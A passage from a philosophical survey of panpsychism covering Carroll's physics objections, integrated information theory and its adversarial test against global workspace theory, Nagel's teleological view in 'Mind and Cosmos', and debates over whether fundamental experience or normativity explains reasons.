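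According to the Core Theory, what happens to a field at one point depends only on the fields at that point, so an electron in a brain obeys the same equations as an electron in a rock. Physicists usually test a few particles at a time, while a brain contains about 10²⁷, and Carroll admits that existing data do not strictly rule out new laws that apply only to complex systems. But such a law would make a field's behavior depend on the complexity of its surroundings, which the Core Theory does not allow. Brains are also sparse by the standards of particle physics. If you divide one into cubes as wide as a standard length for the electron, there is only about one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

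He also has an argument about conscious particles. Physicists predict how electrons scatter by adding up contributions from every state an electron can be in, including its two states of spin. If any electron could also be either happy or sad, whatever its physical state, those moods would add more states and change the predictions. Experiments show that the present predictions are correct. So any feelings an electron has are either determined by its physical state or unlike every other property in physics. This is one of the few cases in which experiments limit what a panpsychist can plausibly believe.

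Most Russellian monists can accept that an electron's physical state determines what it feels. Carroll replies that experience is then redundant. If a physical state always leads to a certain feeling, which always leads to a certain behaviour, we can predict the behaviour from the physical state alone.

Goff answers by comparing consciousness to computer hardware. In Conscience and Consciousness' *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021), he reports that Carroll accepts part of the comparison, conceding that if panpsychism is true, consciousness underlies Goff's behaviour in the way that hardware underlies a computer's. You can predict a chess program's next move from its code alone, but without the hardware there would be no move. Carroll's argument about leaving out the feeling therefore shows only that we can make predictions without mentioning experience, not that experience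 does nothing.

However, the same program can run on different machines, so you can learn very little from its moves about what the machine is made of. If consciousness is like hardware, human behaviour gives us equally little reason to think it exists. Carroll similarly argues that a world with the same physics but no experience would contain a zombie Goff, who would write the same book defending panpsychism. Carroll concludes that people who think zombies are possible should not trust their own introspection. This conclusion is too strong, since a footprint is evidence that someone walked by even though a machine could have made it. But this reply works only if experience produces what we say about it, and Russellian monists have not fully shown how it could.

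In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, Simpson (2024) proposes that the mental properties of the whole cosmos explain why nature has its lawful order. On his view, the cosmos intends certain ends, yet panpsychists need not modify any known law or deny causal closure. This avoids Carroll's objection to new forces, but only because the theory makes no prediction that would distinguish it from ordinary physics.

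### Integrated information theory

Some neuroscientists hope to approach the question by finding out which physical systems are conscious. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the best-known attempt that seems to lead towards panpsychism. Its supporters start with features they believe every experience has and ask what a physical system must be like to support them. One such feature is unity. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point out that seeing the word "HONEYMOON" is more than seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right. They infer that a conscious system must also be unified, so that the whole has effects on itself that its parts would not have separately. They measure this unity with a quantity called phi.

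Two switches that each copy the other's position once a second can illustrate phi. If the left one is on and the right one is off, a second later the left one will be off and the right one on. If we cut the connections and feed each switch random signals, the chance of that outcome falls from 1 to 1/4, because each switch has an even chance of being on or off. The connected pair carried information about its own future that neither switch carried alone. If each switch had only ever copied itself, separating them would have made no difference and phi would be zero. The full calculation also covers past states, and it tests every way of dividing the system to find the division that makes the least difference.

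This definition isn't limited to brains or even living things. Tononi and Koch regard consciousness as a fundamental property of systems with the right causal structure, and they accept that very simple systems can have it. Even two switches might have some faint experience. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe the result as patches of conscious or "proto-conscious" matter tiling space and time. They don't consider this a problem for the theory.

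The theory differs from most panpsychism because it does not allow conscious systems to overlap. Among systems that share parts, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. So if a large region of your cortex is conscious, none of the neurons or electrons in it has a separate experience, whereas micropsychists usually believe the opposite. The theory also implies that heaps of sand, groups of people, and networks in which signals only run forwards are not conscious, however complicated the networks are. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* reports that supporters reject the label "panpsychism" for reasons like these, but adds that the theory fits looser versions of panpsychism, on which only some basic things are conscious. The theory also suits panpsychists who believe in fusion, and Mørch has developed her view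 in this form.

The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and varies from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. Doctors now use a measure based on this difference to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably rival theories too. They add that nobody has calculated phi for a real physical system, and that its definition is not yet precise enough to allow this. The measure used in patients is a rough stand-in for phi. The experiments therefore support a link between integration and consciousness in human brains, but provide hardly any evidence about switches.

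### A contest between two theories

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the most ambitious test of the theory so far, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. It compared the theory with global workspace theory, according to which a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before they saw any results. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

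The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, while watching for certain targets. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
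|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Prediction: best at the back of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. Result: correct. | Prediction: also in the prefrontal cortex. Result: correct for categories such as faces, but largely wrong for which way a face points. |
| How does the brain keep an image in mind? | Prediction: steady activity at the back. Result: correct for categories, wrong for which way a face points. | Prediction: a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and another when it vanishes. Result: only the first burst. |
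| Which areas work in step? | Prediction: lasting synchrony among areas at the back. Result: only brief synchrony. | Prediction: brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas. Result: no support on the agreed measure, some on another. |

The missing second burst is a serious problem for global workspace theory, because the same prefrontal areas responded strongly when the images appeared. The lack of lasting synchrony counts somewhat less against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, while 472 were in the prefrontal cortex. The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. Supporters of global workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

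A clear winner would not have settled the dispute about panpsychism either. Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where and when conscious activity occurs in the brain, and they acknowledge that theorists could revise these claims while keeping the mathematical core of their theory. If global workspace theory had passed every test, a panpsychist could have said that broadcasting joins many simple experiences into one mind that can report what it sees. If integrated information theory had passed instead, a physicalist could have said that consciousness is integrated information, with nothing mental at the basic level. The researchers also relied on people who were plainly awake and could press a button when they saw a target. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set out a further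 test on monkeys and mice, but no one knows how to run such a test on an electron.

### The incredulous stare

Many people reject panpsychism simply because they find it absurd. Philosophers call this reaction the incredulous stare, David Lewis's phrase for how people responded to his claim that other possible worlds are as real as our own.

Philosophers are less often incredulous at panpsychism than they used to be. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of those who answered the question on consciousness, about 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, which explains mental states by the roles they play. About 22% favoured dualism, and 13% favoured the identity of mental states with brain states. Panpsychism had 7.5% and eliminativism, the view that consciousness does not exist, had 4.5%. These figures record opinion and are not evidence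 about whether electrons have experience, but they show that many more philosophers who reject physicalism favour dualism than panpsychism.

Goff argues that panpsychism's strangeness is no reason to reject it, since good scientific theories are often very strange. Hardly anyone would have guessed that a moving clock ticks more slowly, but people came to accept this because experiments supported it. If panpsychism predicts nothing new, experiments can't give someone who starts out thinking it very unlikely a similar reason to change their mind.

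Goff's comparison with Einstein and Lorentz helps him here. If physicists were right to prefer Einstein's theory for its simplicity, then it can be rational to choose between theories that no experiment can tell apart, and critics are wrong to dismiss panpsychism merely because they can't test it.

It is less clear that panpsychism would win on simplicity. Einstein got rid of an undetectable state of absolute rest, whereas panpsychists attribute undetectable experiences to every electron. Goff would say that matter must have some intrinsic nature anyway, but those who doubt this will think he has added something. Einstein also went on to develop general relativity, from which he predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed the prediction during an eclipse in 1919. Panpsychists have not yet derived a comparable prediction from their theory.

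## How does Nagel argue that nature tends toward mind and reason?

In *Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel looks for a theory that could explain why the universe came to contain minds, even if it made no predictions about electrons. He accepts that humans descend from bacteria through billions of years of natural selection, but he doubts that physics and chemistry alone can explain why conscious creatures appeared and why some of them learned to reason and to tell good from bad. He suspects that nature has a built-in tendency to produce such creatures, although nobody designed it to.

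Nagel spends little of his book arguing that physicalism is false. *Nagel and his critics, Part III* (2012) quotes the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who says that Nagel's main goal is "to explore the consequences of its being false". Nagel invites physicalists to read his argument as a conditional: if physical science can't explain minds, it can't fully explain the evolution of creatures with minds. He expects them to welcome this conditional because it shows how much their opponents have to give up.

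In *The Core of 'Mind and Cosmos'* (2013), Nagel lists four ways to resist his conclusion: identify the mind with brain activity or behaviour, deny that it is real, treat it as a fluke, or say that God added it to the physical world. He finds the first two plainly false and the third completely implausible, and he doesn't believe in God.

### What minds are and how they arose

Nagel distinguishes the constitutive question of what makes certain organisms conscious from the historical question of how such organisms came to exist. Answering one may not answer the other. For example, you can know how the gears of a watch move its hands without knowing how watches came to exist.

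Answers to the constitutive question are either reductive or emergent. Nagel calls an answer reductive if it explains a whole by the properties of its parts, whether or not those properties are physical, so panpsychism counts as reductive. In an emergent answer, the parts are purely physical, and special principles connect complex brains with experiences.

Answers to the historical question can be causal, teleological or intentional. A causal answer uses only ordinary laws, a teleological one adds laws that favour certain outcomes, and an intentional one appeals to someone's plan, presumably God's. There are six combinations:

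| | Reductive | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The properties of matter that make up minds also led, by ordinary causes, to the evolution of brains. | Ordinary physical evolution produced brains, and consciousness appeared once they were complex enough. |
| Teleological | Matter has properties that make up minds, and some laws favour steps towards conscious creatures. | Matter is purely physical, but some laws favour steps towards organisms in which consciousness appears. |
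| Intentional | God assembled creatures from matter that could make up minds, or set up the universe so that they would evolve. | God arranged purely physical matter into creatures complex enough for consciousness to appear. |

### The calculator and the colour of blood

The causal and emergent combination is closest to what most biologists believe. Nagel thinks it would give the cause of consciousness without explaining consciousness. He compares this to a pocket calculator. If you type 3 + 5 =, the figure 8 appears, and an engineer could trace every current that lit it up. But you couldn't explain why the calculator gave the right answer without knowing that someone built it to do arithmetic.

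Nagel also imagines several members of a family dying within a short time. If the deaths had unrelated causes, we could explain each one but not why so many people in one family died. A vendetta or an inherited disease would explain that. More generally, what explains a fact may not explain its consequences. Nagel applies this to evolution, which may not explain consciousness even if it explains brains and consciousness follows from brains.

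Sober suggested to Nagel that consciousness might be like the redness of blood, a side effect of something useful. Nagel replies that this would not explain why there are conscious creatures at all. But the example seems to count against this reply. Once we know why animals need haemoglobin and why haemoglobin looks red, nothing about the redness of blood is left to explain, even though natural selection did not favour redness itself. If a similar account leaves consciousness puzzling, that is because we don't understand why brains produce it, which is the constitutive question. Nagel needs the further claim that consciousness is too important a feature of the world to be a side effect.

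Nagel also describes how ordinary evolution could be enough to explain consciousness, an idea he credits to the philosopher Sharon Street. If consciousness is inseparable from the kind of organisation that natural selection favours, such as that which lets an animal perceive things and act on them, then evolution would explain why conscious creatures exist. Nagel calls this a serious option, though he dislikes the unexplained emergence in it. So even by his own standards, consciousness does not require a goal-directed universe.

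### Did minds have to be likely?

Nagel thinks a satisfying explanation would show that minds had a significant chance of arising from the start. Sober objects that a remarkable fact need not have been probable. Your own existence depended on thousands of chance meetings between your ancestors, and nobody infers that the universe had a tendency to produce you. Nagel accepts that coincidences happen, but denies that systematic features of nature could be coincidences. It's hard to tell whether life is a systematic feature because, as he admits, we know of only one case.

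Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg make a related point in *Do You Only Have a Brain?*, published in *The Nation*. About 1% of children born to women over 40 have Down syndrome. They think this adequately explains why a particular child has it, though nobody could have predicted that this child would. Nagel could answer that the mother's age at least makes Down syndrome more likely. It is reasonable to require that an explanation make the result more likely, but this is much weaker than requiring the result to have been likely.

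The size of the universe matters too. Suppose that the chance of life starting on a suitable planet is one in 10¹⁸, and that there are 10²⁰ such planets. Then:

expected number of planets with life = 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 100

Life could be extremely unlikely to arise on any given planet and still be almost certain to arise somewhere. Nobody knows the actual numbers, so life may not have been likely, but we can't infer a special tendency in nature from how hard it was for life to start on earth.

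Nagel also doubts that chemistry could have produced the first living things, or that chance mutations could have supplied enough useful variation since. He calls this a layman's opinion, and says that defenders of intelligent design deserve gratitude for raising such doubts, though he rejects their designer. According to *Article of Interest*, the biologist H. Allen Orr argued in The New York Review of Books that Nagel had not shown any disabling problem for the standard account of evolution. *Tilting Against Naïve Materialism*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, highlights Orr's concession that future science may differ from ours as much as ours does from Aristotle's. This is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't favour teleology over any other unexpected discovery.

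Much of the reception of Nagel's book was hostile. The Weekly Standard illustrated an article defending him with a cover picture of him burning at the stake. Leiter and Weisberg thought the subtitle, *Why the Materialist Neo-Darwinian Conception of Nature Is Almost Certainly False*, would sell the book to people who deny evolution. They had a point, because the subtitle overstates his arguments, which would show at most that the Darwinian account is incomplete. The book still has admirers, and *Anti-Reductionist Philosophy of Science Against Mechanism* (2026) devotes a section to it.

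### Where panpsychism stops

Nagel offers panpsychism as an answer to the constitutive question about consciousness. He says that if purely physical parts produced experience when combined in the right way, it would still seem "like magic", however regularly it happened. As in his 1979 essay, he finds it more intelligible that all matter already has some mental aspect.

Nagel isn't satisfied with this answer, because it offers "only the form of an explanation without any content". It also does little to answer the historical question of how conscious organisms arose. Even if any structure able to guide an animal by sight must have visual experience, because of what its particles are like, this doesn't explain why mutations produced an eye in the first place, or how life began. Natural selection can favour a simple eye, and the experience can help the animal survive, only once the eye exists.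 In the standard account, chemistry explains both how organisms work and how they arose. Panpsychists have no comparable account of how the mental side of particles would have helped to produce organisms.

Nagel doubts that panpsychism can answer even the constitutive question about reason. He uses "reason" to mean the ability to recognise what counts for or against a belief or an action, and to be guided by it. A pain might consist of many fainter feelings, but he can't imagine how understanding a proof could consist of countless tiny acts of understanding. A vast number of simple units, working like the transistors in a computer, might produce the right output without anything understanding it. He concludes that reason probably belongs only to a whole conscious subject, so an emergent account looks more likely.

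However, the combination problem affects feelings too, and Nagel concedes that it troubles panpsychism at every level. He even says that the problem perhaps shouldn't rule out a reductive account of practical reason any more decisively than it rules out a reductive account of tastes.

A panpsychist could also reply that people can reason even if the basic parts of the world cannot. Perhaps reasoning is just what happens when experiences are organised so that they control belief and action in the right way. Nagel would answer that this organisation explains a person's behaviour but not their grasp of why a conclusion follows. If he is right, treating experience as a basic ingredient of the world does not also explain reason.

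### Can evolution vouch for reason?

Nagel sketches a possible explanation of how evolution could have given humans the ability to discover quantum theory, even though their prehistoric ancestors had no use for it. Generalising from experience helps an animal survive, and so does noticing when its expectations conflict. Language then lets people pool and criticise their findings over many generations, and science extends these simple abilities. Nagel calls this explanation far-fetched but allows that it may not be too improbable to accept.

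Some philosophers think evolution gives us reason to distrust our own minds. Nagel cites the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argued in 1993 that natural selection rewards useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. If you believed evolution shaped your mind this way, you would have less reason to trust any of your theories, including the theory of evolution. Nagel agrees that the evolutionary account should weaken our confidence, but he thinks it need not destroy it.

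His own main argument is different, and would apply even if evolution had made us excellent reasoners:

1. To conclude that evolution made your reasoning reliable, you have to reason from evidence.
2. In doing so, you already rely on your reasoning.
3. So the theory of evolution cannot be your basic ground for trusting it.

Nagel contrasts reasoning with sight. When you see a tree, light from it affects your eyes and brain, and you can reasonably think that evolution has made this process accurate. Now suppose you believe you are driving south, but you notice the sun rising on your right. You realize that something must be wrong, because the sun rises in the east, which is on your left when you head south. You trust this inference because you see that your beliefs can't all be true, not because similar inferences helped your ancestors survive. Any argument about your ancestors would rely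 on the same ability to see what can't be true.

Leiter and Weisberg reply with an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people seeking knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't start again from nothing. Similarly, we use some of our beliefs to check others. Leiter and Weisberg add that our confidence in logic comes from the success of the sciences that use it. Nagel can answer that we need logic to see that a science has succeeded, since we must recognise that its predictions agree with what happened. Both Nagel's answer and Neurath's point seem right. Nobody can justify reason from outside it, and Nagel does not claim to.

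The argument therefore concerns what justifies our trust in reason and leaves open where reason came from. Evolution might have produced creatures who see directly that a contradiction can't be true. Nagel answers that we would then need to know what this ability is and how a process that selects for survival could produce it. This is the constitutive question about reason again, which the circularity argument does not settle.

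### Street's dilemma

Nagel extends his argument to value. As a value realist, he thinks some things are good or bad, and some reasons hold, whatever anyone thinks or wants. If you will run over a dog unless you brake, you have a reason to brake, even if you don't care about dogs. Realism of this kind doesn't add strange objects to the world, because it claims only that such truths don't depend on people's attitudes.

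Street, Nagel's colleague at New York University, challenged realists in a 2006 paper, *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill offspring that were not their own, and females might not hold it against them. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the truths they believe in. If there is no relation, evolution could have led us to the right values only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that our ancestors survived because they detected these truths, but a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is really good.

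Nagel thinks Street is right that realism and a Darwinian explanation of our values don't fit together. He keeps realism and gives up the explanation:

1. If natural selection explains our value judgements, we have no reason to think that they detect truths independent of us.
2. Some of them do detect such truths, for example that pain is really bad and not merely something we hate.
3. So natural selection does not explain our value judgements, or at least not all of them.

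Street accepts the first step and rejects the second. As a constructivist, she thinks that values depend on the attitudes of those who have them. Whether she or Nagel has drawn the right conclusion can't be settled by logic alone, because it depends on whether we have better evidence for value realism or for the Darwinian account. Leiter and Weisberg say that no biologist should worry about Nagel's inference. They also deny that realism is common sense, since many ordinary people are relativists about morality. Nagel concedes that realism's radical consequences will only make it less plausible to anyone not already inclined towards it.

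A realist might try to keep both by suggesting that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we then used to discover truths about value, as we used it to discover physics. Nagel himself suggests this in his chapter on cognition, then argues against it in the next. Physics begins with perception, and perceiving things accurately, such as the edge of a cliff, helps an animal survive. Reasoning about value begins with our likes and dislikes, and an aversion to pain protects an animal from injury whether or not pain is bad. So evolution gives us a reason to trust the starting points of physics, but no similar reason to trust those of ethics.

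An obvious reply is that you can tell your own pain is bad by feeling it. Nagel partly agrees, since he thinks that appearance and reality coincide in such cases. But people also judge that a stranger's pain gives them a reason to help, which he thinks they have to discover by reasoning. Even if he is right, the evolutionary argument casts more doubt on our knowledge of value than on value itself, because there could be truths about value that we had no reliable way of finding out.

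### Laws with a direction

If ordinary evolution can't account for reason and value, and God did not intervene, Nagel thinks the best remaining option may be teleological laws. For such laws to hold, he says, the ordinary laws of physics must leave several futures open, each with a certain probability. Some of those futures must also be more likely than physics alone implies, because they lead towards a certain kind of outcome.

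For example, suppose physics gives a molecule a 50% chance of changing in each of two ways, and only one of the changes is a step towards a molecule that can copy itself. A teleological law might raise the chance of that change to 60% because of what it could lead to later. No one has to choose or plan this. Nagel insists that such a law must hold throughout nature, since otherwise it would merely describe what happened once on earth.

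Laws without a purpose behind them could have favoured any outcome, and Nagel suggests that nature's laws favour value. He says that even a bacterium can do well or badly, whereas a rock cannot. Lott (2014), in *Explaining Value*, describes value on this account as the *telos*, or end, that explains the evolution of living things. In Nagel's words, "there is life because life is a necessary condition of value". He thinks the universe would have to tend towards many complex forms of life that can do well or badly, rather than towards the good, since life has brought huge amounts of pain as well as pleasure.

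This makes it unclear what value adds to the explanation. If the laws favour complexity and variety, we could state them without mentioning value. If they favour value because it is worth having, it is hard to see why they would favour lives full of suffering as much as happy ones.

Carroll objects that such laws would conflict with physics. In a 2013 post about the book, he asks at what point particles stopped following the known equations, and whether energy was conserved when they did. Quantum chance doesn't help Nagel any more than it helps believers in mental forces, because his laws would change the probabilities that quantum theory gives. The shift from 50% to 60% would be easy to detect, because in 1,000 trials the favoured change should happen about 600 times instead of 500, and chance alone rarely moves the result by more than about 30.

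A much smaller effect could still matter. If each of a thousand necessary steps became only 1% more likely, the whole sequence would become about 21,000 times more likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). A 1% relative increase would raise a 50% chance to 50.5%, and a chemist would need tens of thousands of trials to notice the difference. Natural teleology is therefore testable in principle, but Nagel does not say which changes to look at or how large the effect should be. Carroll reasonably complains that there is no theory to test.

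Carroll also questions Nagel's demand for intelligibility. If Nagel can ask why the world is intelligible, Carroll can ask why mind is a basic part of nature, or why the universe has goals. Every theory has to take something as given. Nagel agrees, but he thinks we understand the world better if explanations end with laws that make minds unsurprising. He needs to show that this is a gain, because one can make any fact unsurprising by positing a law that favours it.

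Carroll accepts Nagel's claim that science needs a drastic revision if consciousness isn't physical, but he concludes that consciousness is probably physical, reversing Nagel's argument as Nagel reversed Street's. It is doubtful, though, that nonphysical consciousness would require such a revision. Russellian monists deny that physics captures consciousness, but they don't change its equations. On the emergent and causal option, physical evolution proceeds as usual until conscious creatures appear. The conflict with physics comes from Nagel's further claim that something must have made minds likely.

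### Purposes without a designer

A theist may object that Nagel wants the benefits of a plan without a planner. When you put the kettle on to make tea, you do it because you have thought of the tea and want it, not because the future tea acts on the kettle. A molecule has no thoughts about the creatures that might descend from it, so it seems mysterious how their value could affect what it does now. The theist can say that God foresaw their value and made the laws of nature accordingly.

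Nagel acknowledges the problem and replies that a law can favour an outcome without anyone wanting it, as long as we can state which outcomes it favours. Either value plays no part in the law, or the value of the outcomes explains why the law holds. For the second possibility he cites the philosopher John Leslie, who thinks the world might exist because it is good that it should. Nagel admits he isn't confident that teleology without intention makes sense, though he doesn't see why it wouldn't. His reply shows that such laws are conceivable. But we understand how a person's wish for something can help bring it about, and we have no comparable understanding of how value alone could.

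So Nagel needs good grounds for preferring his view to theism. One is that theists say little about how God's intention works, beyond pointing to the results they want to explain. Another is that they look for understanding outside the natural world. If God stepped in to make the first living thing, the laws of nature would explain how life is possible but not why it exists, just as they do for aeroplanes.

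The objection about God's intentions is fair, but it applies to natural teleology too, since Nagel says even less about how his laws work. The objection about looking outside nature applies only to a God who intervenes. Nagel acknowledges that God could have created a natural order with teleological laws and then left it alone. He says he does not believe God did so because he lacks the sense of divine purpose that many people have and is strongly averse to the idea of God, and he calls his preference for an explanation within nature "ungrounded".

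## Does fundamental experience explain why there are normative reasons?

Nagel's teleological laws might explain why the universe came to contain creatures that recognise reasons, but not why there are any reasons to recognise. Ordinary panpsychism doesn't explain this either, so panpsychists who want to account for normative reasons need a further premise. They could say that pain and pleasure have value because of how they feel, that some basic things respond to reasons, or that value exists even at the level of particles.

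### The badness of pain

In *The Normative Problem for Panpsychism*, Morozov (2025) argues that pain matters because of how it feels. He borrows an example from the philosopher François Kammerer, in which a man wakes every night, lies paralysed in agony for two hours, then falls asleep and forgets it. The man never acts or talks as if anything were wrong, but what happens to him is terrible, and it would be wrong to do it to someone on purpose. Morozov rejects the idea that the bad thing is the activity in the man's nervous system, because people who know nothing about nerves still know that pain is bad. He adds that nobody could tell from brain scans which of two people was in pain and which was in pleasure unless someone had said how such states feel.

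If Morozov is right, there is a reason to prevent pain wherever it occurs, whatever pain consists in. A dualist can say that a soul's pain is bad because of how it feels, and a physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state can say the same about that state. Panpsychists may have a better explanation of why pain exists, but their rivals can equally accept the premise that pain is bad.

The premise also does not show that particles have value. Blaesi (2022) points out in *The moral parody argument against panpsychism* that some experiences may be neutral, and that the value of an experience may be fully explained in other terms. Even if an electron had a bad experience, that would not make the electron itself bad, just as the badness of a headache does not make the person who has it bad.

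Many reasons also have little to do with feelings. Cracks in a bridge are a reason to believe that it is unsafe, however anyone feels. Even when a reason comes from pain, we still need to explain why one person's pain should give somebody else a reason to act. Some panpsychists hope to do this by showing that people are less separate than they seem. *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* (Roelofs and Kuske 2024) discusses four versions of this idea that Mørch distinguishes. We might all be parts of one whole, share one nature, share one underlying self, or literally be the same person.

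If your neighbour were literally you, ignoring her toothache would be as irrational as ignoring your own. Mørch thinks panpsychism gives only moderate support to the claim that you are your neighbour, and the claim is hard to believe, since you can brush your teeth while she sleeps. The claims about a shared whole and a shared nature are easier to accept, but one part of a whole can still pursue its own interests at the expense of the others. The argument from identity also turns concern for others into concern for oneself, and it does not explain why anyone has a reason to care about their own pain.

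### Basic things that choose

Another possible premise is that some basic things respond to reasons. Goff attributes this ability to the universe in his agentive cosmopsychism, and in other work he considers attributing it to particles. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, he explores a more modest view, pan-agentialism, on which particles freely choose what to do but know nothing about reasons. He claims only that this view should attract people who already believe in consciousness and a strong kind of free will, not that it is true.

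Goff illustrates the view with Anushka, who believes she has a moral duty to be vegan but badly wants to eat some cheese. She might follow her inclination or her belief about what she ought to do. Particles have inclinations but no beliefs about what they ought to do, so they are, in Goff's words, "too stupid to do anything other than follow their inclinations", which is why physicists can predict their behaviour. Humans can respond to reasons because they have free choice and understand reasons. But Goff admits that explaining how people come to know about reasons is a "massive challenge" on any view, and the idea that particles are free does not help to meet it.

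Even if particles did understand reasons, this would not explain why reasons exist. Goff himself treats normative facts as independent of minds, and thinks they affect the world only when agents recognise them. At most, particles that respond to reasons could help explain how humans came to have a similar ability. That ability may not even require consciousness. The philosopher Jen Semler argues that a thing could respond to moral reasons without having any experience, according to *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a summary of her paper by the research group MINT.

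### Bohn's pannormism

The remaining option is to make value basic. Bohn (2017), in *Normativity all the way down*, defends pannormism, the view that if anything has a basic normative property, so do the more basic things that ground it. His argument resembles Nagel's argument for panpsychism, with badness in place of experience:

1. Some things have a basic normative property, meaning one that has no full explanation in other terms. For example, a severe epileptic seizure is bad.
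2. More basic things ground the seizure, namely a great many neurons firing out of control.
3. If so, then either badness is not basic after all, or it emerges in the seizure without explanation, or the neuron firings are bad.
4. Badness is basic, and basic properties do not emerge in this way.
5. So the neuron firings are bad.

Bohn calls the general rule the trickle-down principle:

if x has F, and the ys ground x, then the ys have F

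Here F is any basic normative property, and the ys are one or more things. The rule applies again to its own results. If the behaviour of atoms grounds the neuron firings, then that behaviour is bad too, and so is the behaviour of whatever makes up the atoms. The badness continues down to the smallest things, or for ever if there are none.

This sounds absurd if it means that each particle in the patient's brain is bad, and Bohn himself finds that incredible. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say that only some of the neuron firings are bad, since nothing seems to settle which ones. He prefers to say that the firings are bad together, although none of them is bad alone. Similarly, a band can be bad even if every musician in it is good. The comparison is imperfect, because the band is bad due to how the musicians play together, whereas Bohn thinks that nothing further explains why the neuron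 firings are bad together.

Bohn recommends the same idea to panpsychists. If consciousness belongs to many particles together and to none of them alone, there are no tiny minds to combine. The philosopher O'Conaill objected in 2021 that this is hardly better than emergence, because in both cases a basic property appears only when particles are arranged in certain ways. Bohn answers that explanations must stop somewhere, and that basic things with basic properties are a good place to stop. Nobody expects an explanation of why some particles have negative charge. But an electron keeps its charge wherever it goes, while a group of neurons is bad only when it fires in certain patterns, so it is natural to ask why those patterns make it bad.

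Blaesi makes a related point. When a party is grounded in people dancing and drinking, we can explain the connection by saying what a party is. If Bohn can't similarly explain how the badness of particles grounds the badness of a seizure, he has to accept an unexplained connection, even though he rejects emergence for being unexplained.

Even if Bohn's argument succeeds, pannormism doesn't explain why there are normative reasons. The argument's first step is that badness can't be fully explained in other terms. We would learn that badness is found among the particles as well as in the seizure, but not why anything is bad. It also seems more natural to explain the badness of the parts by the badness of the whole. A seizure is bad because it frightens and injures someone, and if the neuron firings are bad at all, that is because they make up the seizure.

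### Moral particles

Blaesi uses similar reasoning to attack panpsychism. He argues that the usual case for conscious particles would work just as well for particles with normative properties, a view he calls panmoralism. The two arguments run roughly as follows:

| | Argument for panpsychism | Moral parallel |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | People have experiences, which arise from the matter in their brains. | Some acts are wrong, and their wrongness arises from what happens in the physical world. |
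| Why physics is not enough | Mary, the colour scientist, knows all the physical facts but not what it is like to see red. | "Moral Mary" knows all the physical facts but lacks whatever gives people moral concepts, so she does not know that cruelty is wrong. |
| Why extra laws are unattractive | Basic laws linking brains to experiences would make nature more complicated and mysterious. | Basic laws linking physical events to wrongness would do so too. |
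| Conclusion | The experiences of basic things ground human experience. | Normative properties of basic things ground moral facts. |

Hardly anyone believes in moral particles, so Blaesi concludes that something must be wrong with the argument for conscious particles. Panmoralism also has a disturbing consequence. If torture is wrong because of a hidden property of particles, then those particles might have lacked that property, and torture could have been acceptable even though its victims suffered exactly as they do now.

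Panpsychists could reply that they are more certain of their experiences than of any moral fact. This is reasonable, since it is easier to doubt that cruelty is objectively wrong than to doubt that you are in pain. But the reply offers little help to panpsychists who are also value realists, because they accept the starting points of both arguments.

Panpsychists might instead point to causation. They place experience inside matter partly so that pain can cause an arm to move, and wrongness doesn't seem to cause anything. Blaesi notes, however, that the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon gave moral properties causal roles, as when people cite injustice as a cause of revolution. A panpsychist could say that hunger and anger caused the revolution, but it isn't obvious that this rules out a causal role for injustice.

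A better reply about the extra laws is that a value realist need not believe in a moral law that merely happens to hold in our universe, or that took effect once matter became complex enough. Most dualists think the laws linking brains to experiences could have been different, which is why they think zombies are possible. But very few philosophers think that a world with exactly the same agony could have had different basic moral truths. Bohn is an exception, because he allows that a world could match ours in every other respect and contain no value.

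A drawback of this reply is that it commits panpsychists to a necessary connection between agony and badness that no one could deduce from non-moral facts alone, which is the same sort of connection that physicalists claim holds between brain states and experience. Panpsychists can answer that someone who knows what agony is like can see by reflection that it is bad, but no one can tell by reflecting on neurons that their activity is painful. This difference between the arguments seems real, and it also suggests that moral facts don't need hidden properties of particles to support them.

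### Realists and necessary truths

Pannormists and panmoralists assume that reasons must belong to whatever the world is made of. Many value realists disagree, including Parfit and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon separates ordinary facts from the normative truths that apply to them. For example, it is an ordinary fact that a piece of metal has a sharp edge, and a normative truth that if pressing your hand against an edge would injure you, you have a reason not to do it. This normative truth is necessary, so it would hold even if the metal had been blunt. Parfit similarly compares basic normative truths to those of mathematics, which do not depend on what the world is made of.

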